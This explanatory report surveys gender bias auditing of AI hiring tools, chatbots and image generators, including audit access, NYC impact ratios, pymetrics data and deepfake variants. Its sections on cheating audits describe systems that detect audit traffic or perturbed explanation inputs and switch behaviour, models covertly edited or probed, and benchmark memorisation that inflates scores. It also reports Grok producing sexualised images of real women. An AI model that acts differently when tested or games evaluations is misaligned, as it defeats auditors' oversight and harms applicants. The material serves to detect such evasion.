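A third option is to remove the stereotype but keep the model's ability to recognize gender. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B to label names and jobs as male or female. They removed the sparse autoencoder features that most influenced its answers about names. Accuracy on names rose from 87.3% to 88.0%, while a measure of how far the job labels departed from an even split fell by 6.1%.

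They conclude that stereotyping and recognition use separate mechanisms. The evidence for gender is weak, because three of the 41 jobs (cook, CEO and supervisor) account for nearly all of the reduction. In a more encouraging second test, removing features found with the job task raised the model's accuracy on sentences whose pronouns contradict a job stereotype from 69.6% to 79.6%.

Removing those features had side effects, though. In the labelling task, perplexity rose by about 70%, so the output became much less regular. The model's predictions about the education each job requires also moved about a third further from real American figures. Steering features in Claude 3 Sonnet had similar off-target effects.

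A medical model shouldn't always ignore a patient's sex. A doctor should consider an ectopic pregnancy when a young woman has sudden abdominal pain, and a model that can't use the patient's sex might miss it. But models can also use sex in ways they shouldn't. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found stable sex biases in language models, which differed from one model to another. An auditor of a medical system therefore needs some matched pairs for which the answers should be the same and others for which they should differ.

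Blindness to gender is a reasonable goal for interview decisions if the employer's standard is that gender shouldn't count, but a poor one for a general assistant that also answers medical questions and has to use the right pronouns. Affine concept editing is practical here because an operator can turn it on for screening and off for everything else. With neuron editing or fine-tuning, the operator would have to keep two versions of the model.

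### A procedure for retesting

1. Before making the correction, write down the largest acceptable gap and the tasks in which the model still has to recognise gender.
2. Test the correction on new texts, including the employer's real prompt, company description and selection rules.
3. Run the same matched pairs before and after the correction, and report each prompt and occupation separately, with enough pairs in each to detect the largest acceptable gap.
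4. Compare the result with edits to random directions or neurons.
5. Remove names and pronouns, and signal gender through a women's college or a men's sports team instead. This tests whether the correction covers indirect signs of gender.
6. Train new classifiers, including non-linear ones, to predict gender from the corrected activations within each occupation. If they succeed, use activation patching to check whether the remaining information changes decisions.
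7. Compare interview rates for each gender as well as the gap between them, and have a recruiter review candidates whose result changed.
8. Check for side effects on general knowledge, pronouns, any medical questions the system will receive, and gaps by race and age.
9. Repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model or the employer changes the prompt.

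## Auditing systems whose weights are not public

Many employers buy their screening tools from a few specialist vendors, which usually keep the weights private. Without a vendor's help, an auditor can't measure a gender direction in such a tool or swap its activations. Researchers disagree about how much this limits an audit.

### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send queries will miss too much. There are more possible résumés than anyone could test, so auditors of even a simple screening tool have to guess which ones matter. However many queries they send, they can't prove that they have found every failure.

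Queries also test the whole system at once. Suppose a vendor adds a filter that changes "he" and "she" to "they" in a model's summaries of candidates. The auditor would see neutral text and couldn't tell whether the model itself stereotypes people, which would matter to a customer who uses the model without the filter.

Auditors with white-box access can also fine-tune a model to see whether an old problem returns. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a language model's safety training. An employer who fine-tunes a vendor's model on past hiring decisions might similarly bring back a gender bias.

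Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access. Two models can behave differently even if they share the same training data or design, so an auditor who sees only the data or design can't tell how the finished product will treat people. Black-box access lets the auditor test the finished product by querying it. It also protects trade secrets, can be used before launch, and lets an auditor give every vendor the same test.

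Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices, and that some audits need more access. But Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process, whereas Casper and colleagues want white-box and outside-the-box access whenever an audit has to be rigorous.

For gender bias, the answer depends on what the auditor wants to know:

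| Question | With queries alone | With more access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does changing the name on a résumé change the decision? | Yes, an auditor can test this directly | Adds little |
| Would a gap appear with other prompts? | Only for the prompts tested | Encoded bias gives a reason to keep looking |
| Which part of the model causes the gap? | No | Activation patching can suggest an answer |
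| Where did the model learn the association? | No | Training data and checkpoints can help |
| How many real applicants did the gap affect? | No | Hiring records can help |

The second question is the best test of the disagreement. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points when their prompts included realistic company details, which supports the point that results depend on the auditor's guesses. But they found such gaps in closed models using only queries, so a better black-box test was enough. Internal measurements were more useful for the fine-tuned Llama model. Its activations still separated jobs by gender, which was a reason to distrust its even-handed short answers. Its bedtime stories were in fact as stereotyped as before fine-tuning.

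Queries are the right starting point for an audit of hiring decisions. They are often the strongest evidence that a bias exists, but they are much weaker evidence that a system has none.

### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur also compare an audit to a statistical test, in which the starting assumption acts as a legal presumption and the choice of assumption can decide the result.

The small audit of 300 matched pairs discussed earlier would give an interval for the gender gap of about −0.7 to 4.5 percentage points. If the law presumes that a tool is fair until an auditor proves otherwise, the tool passes, because the interval includes zero. If the vendor has to prove that the gap is below two points, the tool fails, because the interval extends well beyond two.

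The presumption also affects how much access a vendor will want to give. A vendor benefits from a small, inconclusive audit under the first rule but needs a large one to pass under the second, which gives it a reason to allow more queries.

### Between queries and a full copy

Auditors can study a model's internals without copying its weights, for example through a research interface that runs their code on the developer's servers. An auditor could send male and female versions of a thousand résumés, remove a gender direction at one layer, and receive only the change in interview decisions. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any internal test but can't copy the weights.

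The difficulty is deciding which results the interface may return. A single gender score per résumé reveals very little about the model's billions of weights, but some internal numbers could let someone reconstruct part of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They also describe a proposal in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then send them to the developer to run on the real model and data.

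Developers could instead invite auditors to work with the full model in a secure room on their premises. This is more flexible than an interface but costs more, because the auditors have to be on site. Nuclear inspection is a precedent, with the International Atomic Energy Agency employing more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors under confidentiality agreements needn't pose a greater risk of leaks than employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

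A contract can give an auditor almost any level of access, but the auditor's independence may depend on who pays. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the company hires, from third-party auditors such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. A hired auditor may get better access but also has a reason to keep the client happy. American financial auditors face the same conflict of interest, and the law sets rules for their independence and puts them under a public oversight board.

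Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to trust the developer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights, and can't later substitute different weights that match it. When an auditor queries the model, the developer attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, which shows, without revealing the committed weights, that they produced the answer. If the developer also attaches such proofs to real hiring decisions, applicants and regulators can check that the audited model is the one in use.

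Producing these proofs takes far more computing power than running the model, so they are more practical for a small scoring model than for a large language model. They also prove only that the calculation was correct, so a vendor could prove that its model's gender gap was zero on a badly chosen set of résumés.

### Auditing hiring records in New York

An auditor can also test a hiring tool without querying it, by examining its past decisions. New York City's Local Law 144 makes this the normal method. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country. The city adopted its detailed rules in April 2023, according to National Law Review's *NYC DCWP Adopts Rules to Implement Law Governing Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

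An employer can't use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. As Cen and Alur explain, the auditor has to compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

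Suppose a tool recommends 90 of 200 women and 150 of 250 men for one job. The selection rates are 45% and 60%, so the impact ratio for women is 45 / 60 = 0.75.

Local Law 144 doesn't set a passing score. Federal guidance uses the "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. To check this, the auditor first finds the overall selection rate, 240 / 450, or 53.3%, and then calculates:

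*z* = (0.60 − 0.45) / √[0.533 × 0.467 × (1/200 + 1/250)] ≈ 3.2

A *z* of at least 1.96 counts as significant, so this tool shows adverse impact on women. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, *z* would be 1.0, and the auditor couldn't rule out chance.

The ratio depends heavily on how many people a tool selects. In the earlier matched-pair hiring test, GPT-3.5-turbo approved most candidates, and women's ratio was 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku approved only a quarter of candidates, and men's ratio was 0.79, just below the threshold. Yet GPT-3.5-turbo rejected women about 25% more often than men, so rejection rates can differ substantially even when the ratio is close to one.

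An impact ratio also differs from a gender gap between matched pairs because it compares results for women and men who may also differ in experience. Matched pairs test only whether the tool responds to the signal of gender, so a tool that gives the same answer to Emily and Ryan when their résumés match could still have a low ratio for women if it marks down career breaks.

The New York rules also leave gaps in the data, because auditors may not infer a person's gender or race and must exclude anyone who didn't report it. If too few records remain, auditors can use invented test cases, but the rules give little guidance on how to make them.

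### The pymetrics records

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what hiring records can add to an audit. The Stanford-led study examined about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022.

Applicants to these positions played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then scored applicants from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Employers probably rejected most of the others without a person looking at them.

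Researchers at pymetrics had previously pooled all the applications and found no racial difference large enough to break the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the pooled data, then analysed each position separately:

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
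| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Women | 55.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Men | 55.7% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

The pooled ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which looks acceptable. But about a quarter of their applications went to positions where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was significant. Pooling can hide such gaps just as an average over occupations can. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. (The article describes the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications.)

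The study found far less adverse impact by gender than by race. Seventeen positions showed adverse impact on women and one on men. If women applying to those 17 positions had done as well as men, the models would have recommended 1,218 more of their applications. The equivalent figure for Black applicants, at the positions that disadvantaged them, was 11,513.

This is good evidence that large gender gaps were rare at pymetrics, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones. If the tool recommended 50% of women and 60% of men for a position, the ratio would be 0.83, which wouldn't count as a large gap. About 52% of applicants had no recorded gender. Since the tool used games rather than résumés, the result is only weak evidence about language models that read names and job histories.

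An audit that looked only at gender would also have missed most of the adverse impact on Black women. Nearly 44% of their applications went to positions with adverse impact on them, compared with 35% for Black men. Both figures are higher than the 26% for all Black applicants, partly because the researchers compared each combination of race and gender with the most selected combination, which tends to have a higher selection rate than the most selected race. Overall, though, Black women were selected at a slightly higher rate than Black men.

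An earlier study shows why records matter even when auditors can inspect a tool directly. External researchers funded by Pymetrics inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company constrained the models during training to avoid adverse impact. The later findings are compatible with this result. The seven models may have been among the better ones, and a model that passes during training can still produce a gap among real applicants, who may differ from the people in the training data.

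The records also linked each person's applications to different employers. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, which is more than independent decisions would produce. An audit of a single employer can't detect this. With enough data on gender, an auditor could check whether women were more likely than men to be rejected everywhere.

Bommasani and colleagues did not need the weights because they used stored scores and, for one experiment, asked pymetrics to run 1,000 random applicants through 495 of its models. Their contract let pymetrics review the paper for 30 days and remove confidential information, but not veto the findings. The company could also start fixing problems before publication and have the paper mention those efforts.

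The arrangement depended on the vendor's goodwill, and the researchers worry that their results will discourage other companies from sharing data. They want legislators to consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms.

### How ChatGPT responds to users' names

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI used the company's real usage records, which outsiders can't see, to test whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. They use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness to the person using the system, rather than to someone the system judges. ChatGPT may know a user's name from an earlier chat or from a request to draft an email.

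The researchers gave the model the same request with different names, such as John and Amanda, and compared the responses. They had GPT-4o judge whether any difference reflected a harmful stereotype, without showing it which name each response was for. Because GPT-4o read the private transcripts and reported only general patterns, the researchers could study millions of real requests without reading the chats.

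OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) found that the quality of answers didn't depend on the user's name. GPT-4o found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% of cases in some areas for older models. Requests to write a story produced these stereotypes most often. Users with female-sounding names also got more stories with female main characters, which some of them might welcome.

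A rate of 0.1% is low for one user, but it amounts to about 1,000 cases in every million. The rate also depends on GPT-4o's judgement. On a set of public chats, GPT-4o agreed with human raters about gender more than 90% of the time. This is weak evidence that it can detect such a rare problem, because if only one case in a thousand contained a stereotype, a rater who never reported one would be right 99.9% of the time. Agreement on the stereotyped cases alone would be more informative.

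The study compared outputs, so an outsider with black-box access could run a similar test. OpenAI published its instructions to the models to make this easier. But an outsider would have to guess what people ask ChatGPT, and the result depends on the mix of requests. A test with only story prompts would exaggerate the overall rate, and a test without any could miss the main problem.

OpenAI decided what counted as a harmful stereotype, which model judged the answers, and which results to publish. An independent auditor working at OpenAI's offices could repeat the analysis with a different judge model and a fresh sample of chats, without taking any private data away.

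### When the audited company cheats

Cen and Alur write that black-box tests of an AI system are guaranteed to show how it would behave in practice. This is true only if the auditor tests the same system that everyone else uses. A company could recognise the auditor's account and switch to a corrected version, or change the answers to known test questions, as Casper and colleagues warn.

Matched pairs are particularly easy to recognise. If two résumés arrive a minute apart and differ only in the name, a program could return the first answer again, and the measured gender gap would be zero. To prevent this, auditors can send the two versions from different accounts on different days, mixed with ordinary applications. Alternatively, they can send only one version of each résumé and choose the gender at random, but they would then need a much larger sample.

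To detect a special version, auditors can send the same test through the official audit channel and through an ordinary customer's account. Suppose that each test has 5,000 pairs and the system behaves like GPT-3.5-turbo. The standard error of each gap is about 0.33 points, so the standard error of the difference between them is:

√(0.33² + 0.33²) ≈ 0.47 points

A difference of more than about 0.9 points would therefore be unlikely to arise by chance. If the audit channel showed no gap and the customer account showed a gap of 1.92 points, the auditor would almost certainly notice the difference.

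An auditor can also check whether a hiring system has changed by asking the vendor to rescore stored applications and comparing the results with the original scores. Pymetrics' models give the same person the same score each time, so a mismatch would mean that something had changed. The change might be a routine update, so the auditor should ask for a dated list of versions before alleging wrongdoing. A language model's output can vary from one run to the next, which makes small mismatches harder to interpret.

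A company can also choose which records to hand over. Local Law 144 lets employers leave out some past data, such as particular months, as long as they disclose the omission. If an employer drops a month in which it mostly hired engineers, an auditor should recalculate the ratios with that month included.

Explanations can be used to mislead auditors more subtly. Many explanation methods delete or change parts of an input and record how the score moves. The altered inputs often look unnatural, so a system built to deceive could detect them and send them to a second model that considers only skills. The explanation would then show no effect of gender, even though the first model still used gender to score real applicants.

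An auditor can catch a false explanation by testing what it predicts. If the explanation is that only skills matter, changing the name from Ryan to Emily on a complete, realistic résumé should not change the decision. White-box access allows a stronger test, but only if the weights the company supplies are the ones running on its servers, so the auditor should check that too.

### What the law requires in late 2026

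American law has long allowed investigators to examine unequal hiring results without first proving that an employer meant to discriminate. A low impact ratio can lead to an investigation under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, but the employer may be able to justify the practice. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order has made the future of this approach uncertain at the federal level.

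DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", partly because of poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection agreed to most of the recommended changes, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

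The department has since gained staff, money and a data analysis division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (WilmerHale, 2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. More inspectors may not solve the underlying problem, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. The official guidance also appears to let auditors pool a vendor's data across employers, which is how the racial gaps at pymetrics stayed hidden.

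Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI for them (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The text of Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further, requiring both developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, so employers should check the current text rather than summaries of the original.

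The EU's AI Act classifies hiring tools as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring tools. A vendor's current duties depend on whether the postponement has been adopted.

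Article 10 also lets providers process sensitive personal data when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. European privacy law treats ethnicity, but not sex, as sensitive, so the exception matters more for finding bias against Black women than for simply comparing men and women.

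The new state laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems, don't require developers to test for gender bias. California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar focus. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to an employer who uses one of these models.

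### What an audit report should disclose

"An independent audit found no gender bias" could describe a week inside the company or 300 queries through a special account. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing the auditors' access and methods. For a gender bias audit, the report should state:

- which version of the system the auditors tested, when, and with what prompts, settings and filters
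- whether they used an ordinary customer account, a special interface, the weights or past records
- how they confirmed that it was the version real applicants face
- who chose the test cases or records, what they left out, and how many people had no recorded gender
- whether the results cover each position separately or pool them
- whether the company knew the tests in advance
- who paid, and whether the company could delay, edit or block publication
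- what access the auditors requested and didn't get

Bommasani and colleagues set a good example by printing their data agreement with pymetrics. In most reports, a short statement would be enough: "We sent 5,000 matched pairs to the November version through an ordinary customer account. The vendor didn't know our test cases. It refused access to its hiring records, so we can't say how many women the gap affected."

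## Weighing open release against misuse

Open weights help outsiders repeat tests and trace a bias inside a model, but they also let anyone who downloads the model modify it. For gender, this conflict is sharpest with image generators. Researchers use open ones to measure how the models depict women at work, while other people adapt the same models to make sexual images of real women without their consent.

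### Measuring stereotyped pictures

A text-to-image model converts a prompt into a list of numbers called a text embedding. It then starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the embedding, until a picture appears. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) compared three such models on 146 occupations, using prompts like "Photo portrait of a laboratory technician". Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 had open weights, while OpenAI's DALL·E 2 was closed.

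The people in these pictures don't exist, so nobody can look up their gender. The researchers therefore made 2,040 reference pictures from prompts that named an ethnicity or a gender, and had software sort them into 24 clusters by appearance. They then counted how many occupation pictures fell into clusters where "woman" was one of the main gender terms:

| Occupations, from fewest to most women | Women among US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
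| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 shows close to the real share of women in occupations where that share is lowest or highest, but too few women in the occupations in between. DALL·E 2 shows too few women throughout, and its relative shortfall is largest in occupations where women hold a quarter to a half of the jobs. These shortfalls are bias amplification, meaning the output is more skewed than the reality or data it is compared with.

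The percentages are approximate because the clusters don't give an exact count of women, but a second method gave the same ranking. When captioning software described the pictures, 38% of the gendered captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4 mentioned a woman, compared with 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2.

Testing whether a model amplifies the bias in its training data requires the data as well as the weights, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Even with both, this is hard. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) studied pictures of lawyers generated by Stable Diffusion, whose training images come from LAION-5B, a public collection. The researchers couldn't easily calculate a baseline for the data because its captions differ from the prompts people type, so they measured how the bias changed with the settings used to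 generate the pictures.

In their 2023 audit, Luccioni and colleagues found the worst result in the closed model, DALL·E 2, using only its outputs. Open weights mainly made the other models' results easier to interpret. OpenAI had announced a technique in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* for prompts like "firefighter" that don't specify race or gender. With this technique, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. That is hard to reconcile with the audit's figure of 6%, but the auditors couldn't tell whether the technique was running during their test, or even whether they were using the same model from one day to the next.

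Open weights also let researchers look for where a stereotype enters a model. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral, feminine and masculine versions of the same prompts at each stage of three Stable Diffusion models, and found differences already in the text embedding. An early difference may not cause the later ones, so swapping embeddings would be a stronger test. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found internal features, such as those for short hair and moustaches, that together shape a figure's apparent gender. One feature, for people seen from the side, affected both gender and age, so an auditor who changes it to correct one should check the other.

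*GLEaN* (2026) examined samples of training data from LAION and found nurses associated with dolls and sexualised costumes. The stereotypes and the sexual content that make these models risky for women partly come from the same pictures.

### Modified copies that target real women

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examines modified image models on the public hosting sites Civitai and Hugging Face. People usually make these variants with low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training takes a small set of photographs and a good home computer, and the resulting file is easy to share.

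The researchers found 34,439 variants on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which in practice meant they were built to depict a particular real person. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. At least one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The tags don't reliably give the person's gender, so the researchers also labelled a separate set of 15,349 variants by hand:

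| Base model | Variants checked | Built to depict a real person | Share of those that target women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 | 95.4% |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 | 97.0% |
| Total | 15,349 | 2,081 | 96.4% |

The researchers inferred gender from names, but mistakes in doing so couldn't change the result much, because 97 of the hundred most popular "Celebrity" variants depicted individual women and one depicted a man.

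It's less certain how many of these variants people use for sexual images. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures and worked from names, tags and descriptions. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude". Both sites restrict sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders have a reason to avoid explicit labels, and some only hinted at sexual use in their descriptions. The counts also leave out anything people made and kept on their own computers.

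An audit of occupations would miss this harm, because a base model could draw equal numbers of male and female engineers and still be a convenient starting point for abusing women.

### What closed systems prevented

A company that runs a model on its own servers can block prompts, filter pictures and suspend accounts. Hawkins and colleagues say that such filters often make non-consensual images harder to produce. But they only help if the company uses them, and in the winter of 2025–26 xAI largely did not. Users of the social network X could give its chatbot, Grok, a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress that person.

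The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, checked a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million pictures. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the nonprofit classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which implies about three million in total. The two estimates are compatible because the nonprofit's includes men and children, and the newspaper's was deliberately conservative.

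With a sample that large, the sampling error is only about 30,000 images either way. The definition of "sexualised" and the AI-assisted sorting affect the estimate more. An AFP report in Mathrubhumi notes that the nonprofit didn't say how many of the images were made without the consent of the person shown, so three million is not a count of non-consensual images.

*Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) describes how governments reacted. X restricted the feature on January 14, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the separate Grok app could still undress real people. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found such images on the platform.

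Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, blames weak safeguards and cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. European law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok.

Keeping a model on company servers therefore gives the company the power to stop misuse, though it may not use it. That power is still useful because X could restrict the feature for everyone on the network in a day, and nobody can do that to a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion.

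Closed access also gave X power over researchers. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh says that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog group, into sexual images made without consent. Closed systems can protect the public, but in this case the public went unprotected and also lost the scrutiny that open systems allow.

### Audit tools that also work in reverse

Some of the risk comes from the audit methods themselves. Affine concept editing, which moves activations to a neutral midpoint *b* along a gender direction *v*, has a more general version with an adjustable strength *k*:

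new *h* = *h* + *k*(*h* · *v* − *b*)*v*

Setting *k* = −1 gives the correction described earlier. Setting *k* = 1 doubles the difference between men and women, so the averages in the earlier example would move from +3 and −1 to +5 and −3.

Doubling a difference in the activations doesn't necessarily double a gap in interviews, but editing gender directions does seem to shift a model's outputs either way. In the tests on pictures of workers, removing a gender direction made a model guess "female" less often for nurses, and adding one made it guess "female" every time. An employer could use such an edit to favour men without leaving any trace in the prompt. Matched pairs would still expose the bias, because they test the model's decisions.

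Classifiers that read gender from activations can serve a different purpose, profiling. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, showed that an open Llama 2 chatbot forms an internal estimate of who is using it. They had language models play 2,400 male and female users, added the words "I think the gender of this user is" to each conversation, and trained simple classifiers, or probes, on the activation at the last word:

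P(user is a woman) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*h* · *θ*))

*θ* is the list of numbers that the probe learns. When *h* · *θ* is 2, the probability is 88%. The best probe was right for 94% of the conversations held back for testing.

The system was less accurate with real users. In a study with 19 people, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average after six exchanges. Over whole conversations, its guesses were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). The researchers had dropped a nonbinary category because gender identity was conflated with sexual orientation in the invented conversations.

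The dashboard showed users the chatbot's guesses about them and let them change the settings, so they could use it as a small audit tool. Three participants found that the chatbot gave fuller answers once they set their gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile". These reports are anecdotal, but the users discovered the bias themselves.

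Seven of the 19 worried about privacy, some specifically about targeted advertising. A company could run the same probe without showing anyone the result and use it to choose advertisements or prices for people who never stated their gender.

Published test sets create another problem. A developer may train on the questions, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them, and the model can then repeat the right answers without being less biased. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the questions:

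measured score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × score on new questions

Test contamination is a practical concern for gender audits, since some models can recite text from BBQ. A model that answers 60% of new questions without a stereotype would score 80% if it had memorised the answers to half the test.

Kapoor and colleagues note that outsiders with information about the training data can check how much of a test that data contains. Where the data is secret, an auditor can keep some questions private, or write new ones and see whether the score drops. Keeping everything private would prevent others from repeating the audit, so it makes sense to publish the method and an older set of questions while holding back the current set.

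### What open weights add to existing risks

Photo editing made fake sexual images possible long before image generators. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the extra risk that open models create beyond existing tools or closed models. Their test has six steps, which they apply to sexual images made without consent:

| Step | Their answer |
| --- | --- |
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups make images of people they know and of public figures |
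| Describe the risk without open models | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already existed, and people used one Telegram bot to make over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| Describe existing defences | Platforms can remove images, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinates removal across several of them |
| Look for evidence of added risk | Users can adapt open models to a specific person, share the result with non-experts and get around safeguards |
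| Ask how easily society can defend itself | Stopping the spread of general image models isn't feasible, but acting against variants made for abuse is |
| State uncertainties | Abuse may move to encrypted or anonymous services, and people will go on misusing models already released |

They conclude that the marginal risk is considerable and that defence looks hard. Their conclusion carries some weight because they are broadly sympathetic to open models, and several worked for organisations that publish or host them, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. They found the evidence on other dangers much less convincing. They judged six of seven published misuse studies incomplete as evidence of added risk.

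How much an open image model adds to the risk of misuse depends on what it is compared with. It adds a great deal compared with a closed generator that has good filters, but for someone who wanted to undress a stranger in a photograph, it added much less compared with Grok in early January 2026. Grok is a good example of why Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed systems are safe.

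The test is also hard to apply to a series of releases, because each new model can seem to add little risk when others are already available. Stable Diffusion had been available for two years when the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, yet uploads of "Celebrity" variants jumped that month. By December, 44% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the whole increase, but it suggests that a better model can add substantial risk even when a worse one is already widely available.

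Open weights matter less for the risks that come from audit methods. Someone who wants a biased hiring model can often get one by changing the prompt, and editing a direction inside the model mainly makes the bias harder to notice. A company that runs a closed chatbot already has the activations it needs to profile users, so open release mainly extends that ability to smaller operators. Test contamination comes from publishing the test, whether or not the model is open.

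### A release can't be undone

Critics of open release also argue that a developer can publish a closed model later but can't recall a published one. Kapoor and colleagues accept this. The developer and the hosting site can stop new downloads, but existing copies keep working and people can pass them on. If wrongly withholding a model and wrongly releasing one were equally likely and equally harmful at first, waiting would be the safer choice.

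Delaying open release can also do harm, because people may already be using the closed version with a bias that outsiders could have traced. Auditors can repeat a test on the same model after an open release because the release is permanent, which is also why it worries critics.

For sexual deepfakes, the argument against open release is strongest before a much better image model comes out. It comes too late for Stable Diffusion. Abusers already have copies, so withdrawing the official one now would inconvenience auditors more than abusers.

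### Four ways to restrict access

Developers have tried several compromises between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Approach | Who has used or supported it | What a gender auditor keeps | What misuse it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staged release | OpenAI, for GPT-2 | Small versions first, then full access | Misuse of the larger versions until their release |
| Gated download | Meta, for the first LLaMA | Full access to the weights, once approved | Casual misuse, until someone leaks a copy |
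| Filtered training data | OpenAI, for DALL·E 2 | Any access the developer allows, but to a model whose gender balance may have changed | Sexual images from the unmodified model |
| Vetted researcher access | Casper and colleagues | Most internal tests, under supervision | Modified copies, but not misuse of the company's own service |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, from 124 million weights in February to 1.5 billion in November, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading text. The delay gave outsiders time to study the smaller versions, which is useful for a gender audit but limited, since a larger model can have a different bias. Anyone could download the full model from November, so staging only delays the risk of misuse.

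A limited preview works similarly without publishing weights. OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to a small group in April 2022, and some of them flagged biased pictures. The company used their reports to develop and evaluate its technique for generating more diverse images.

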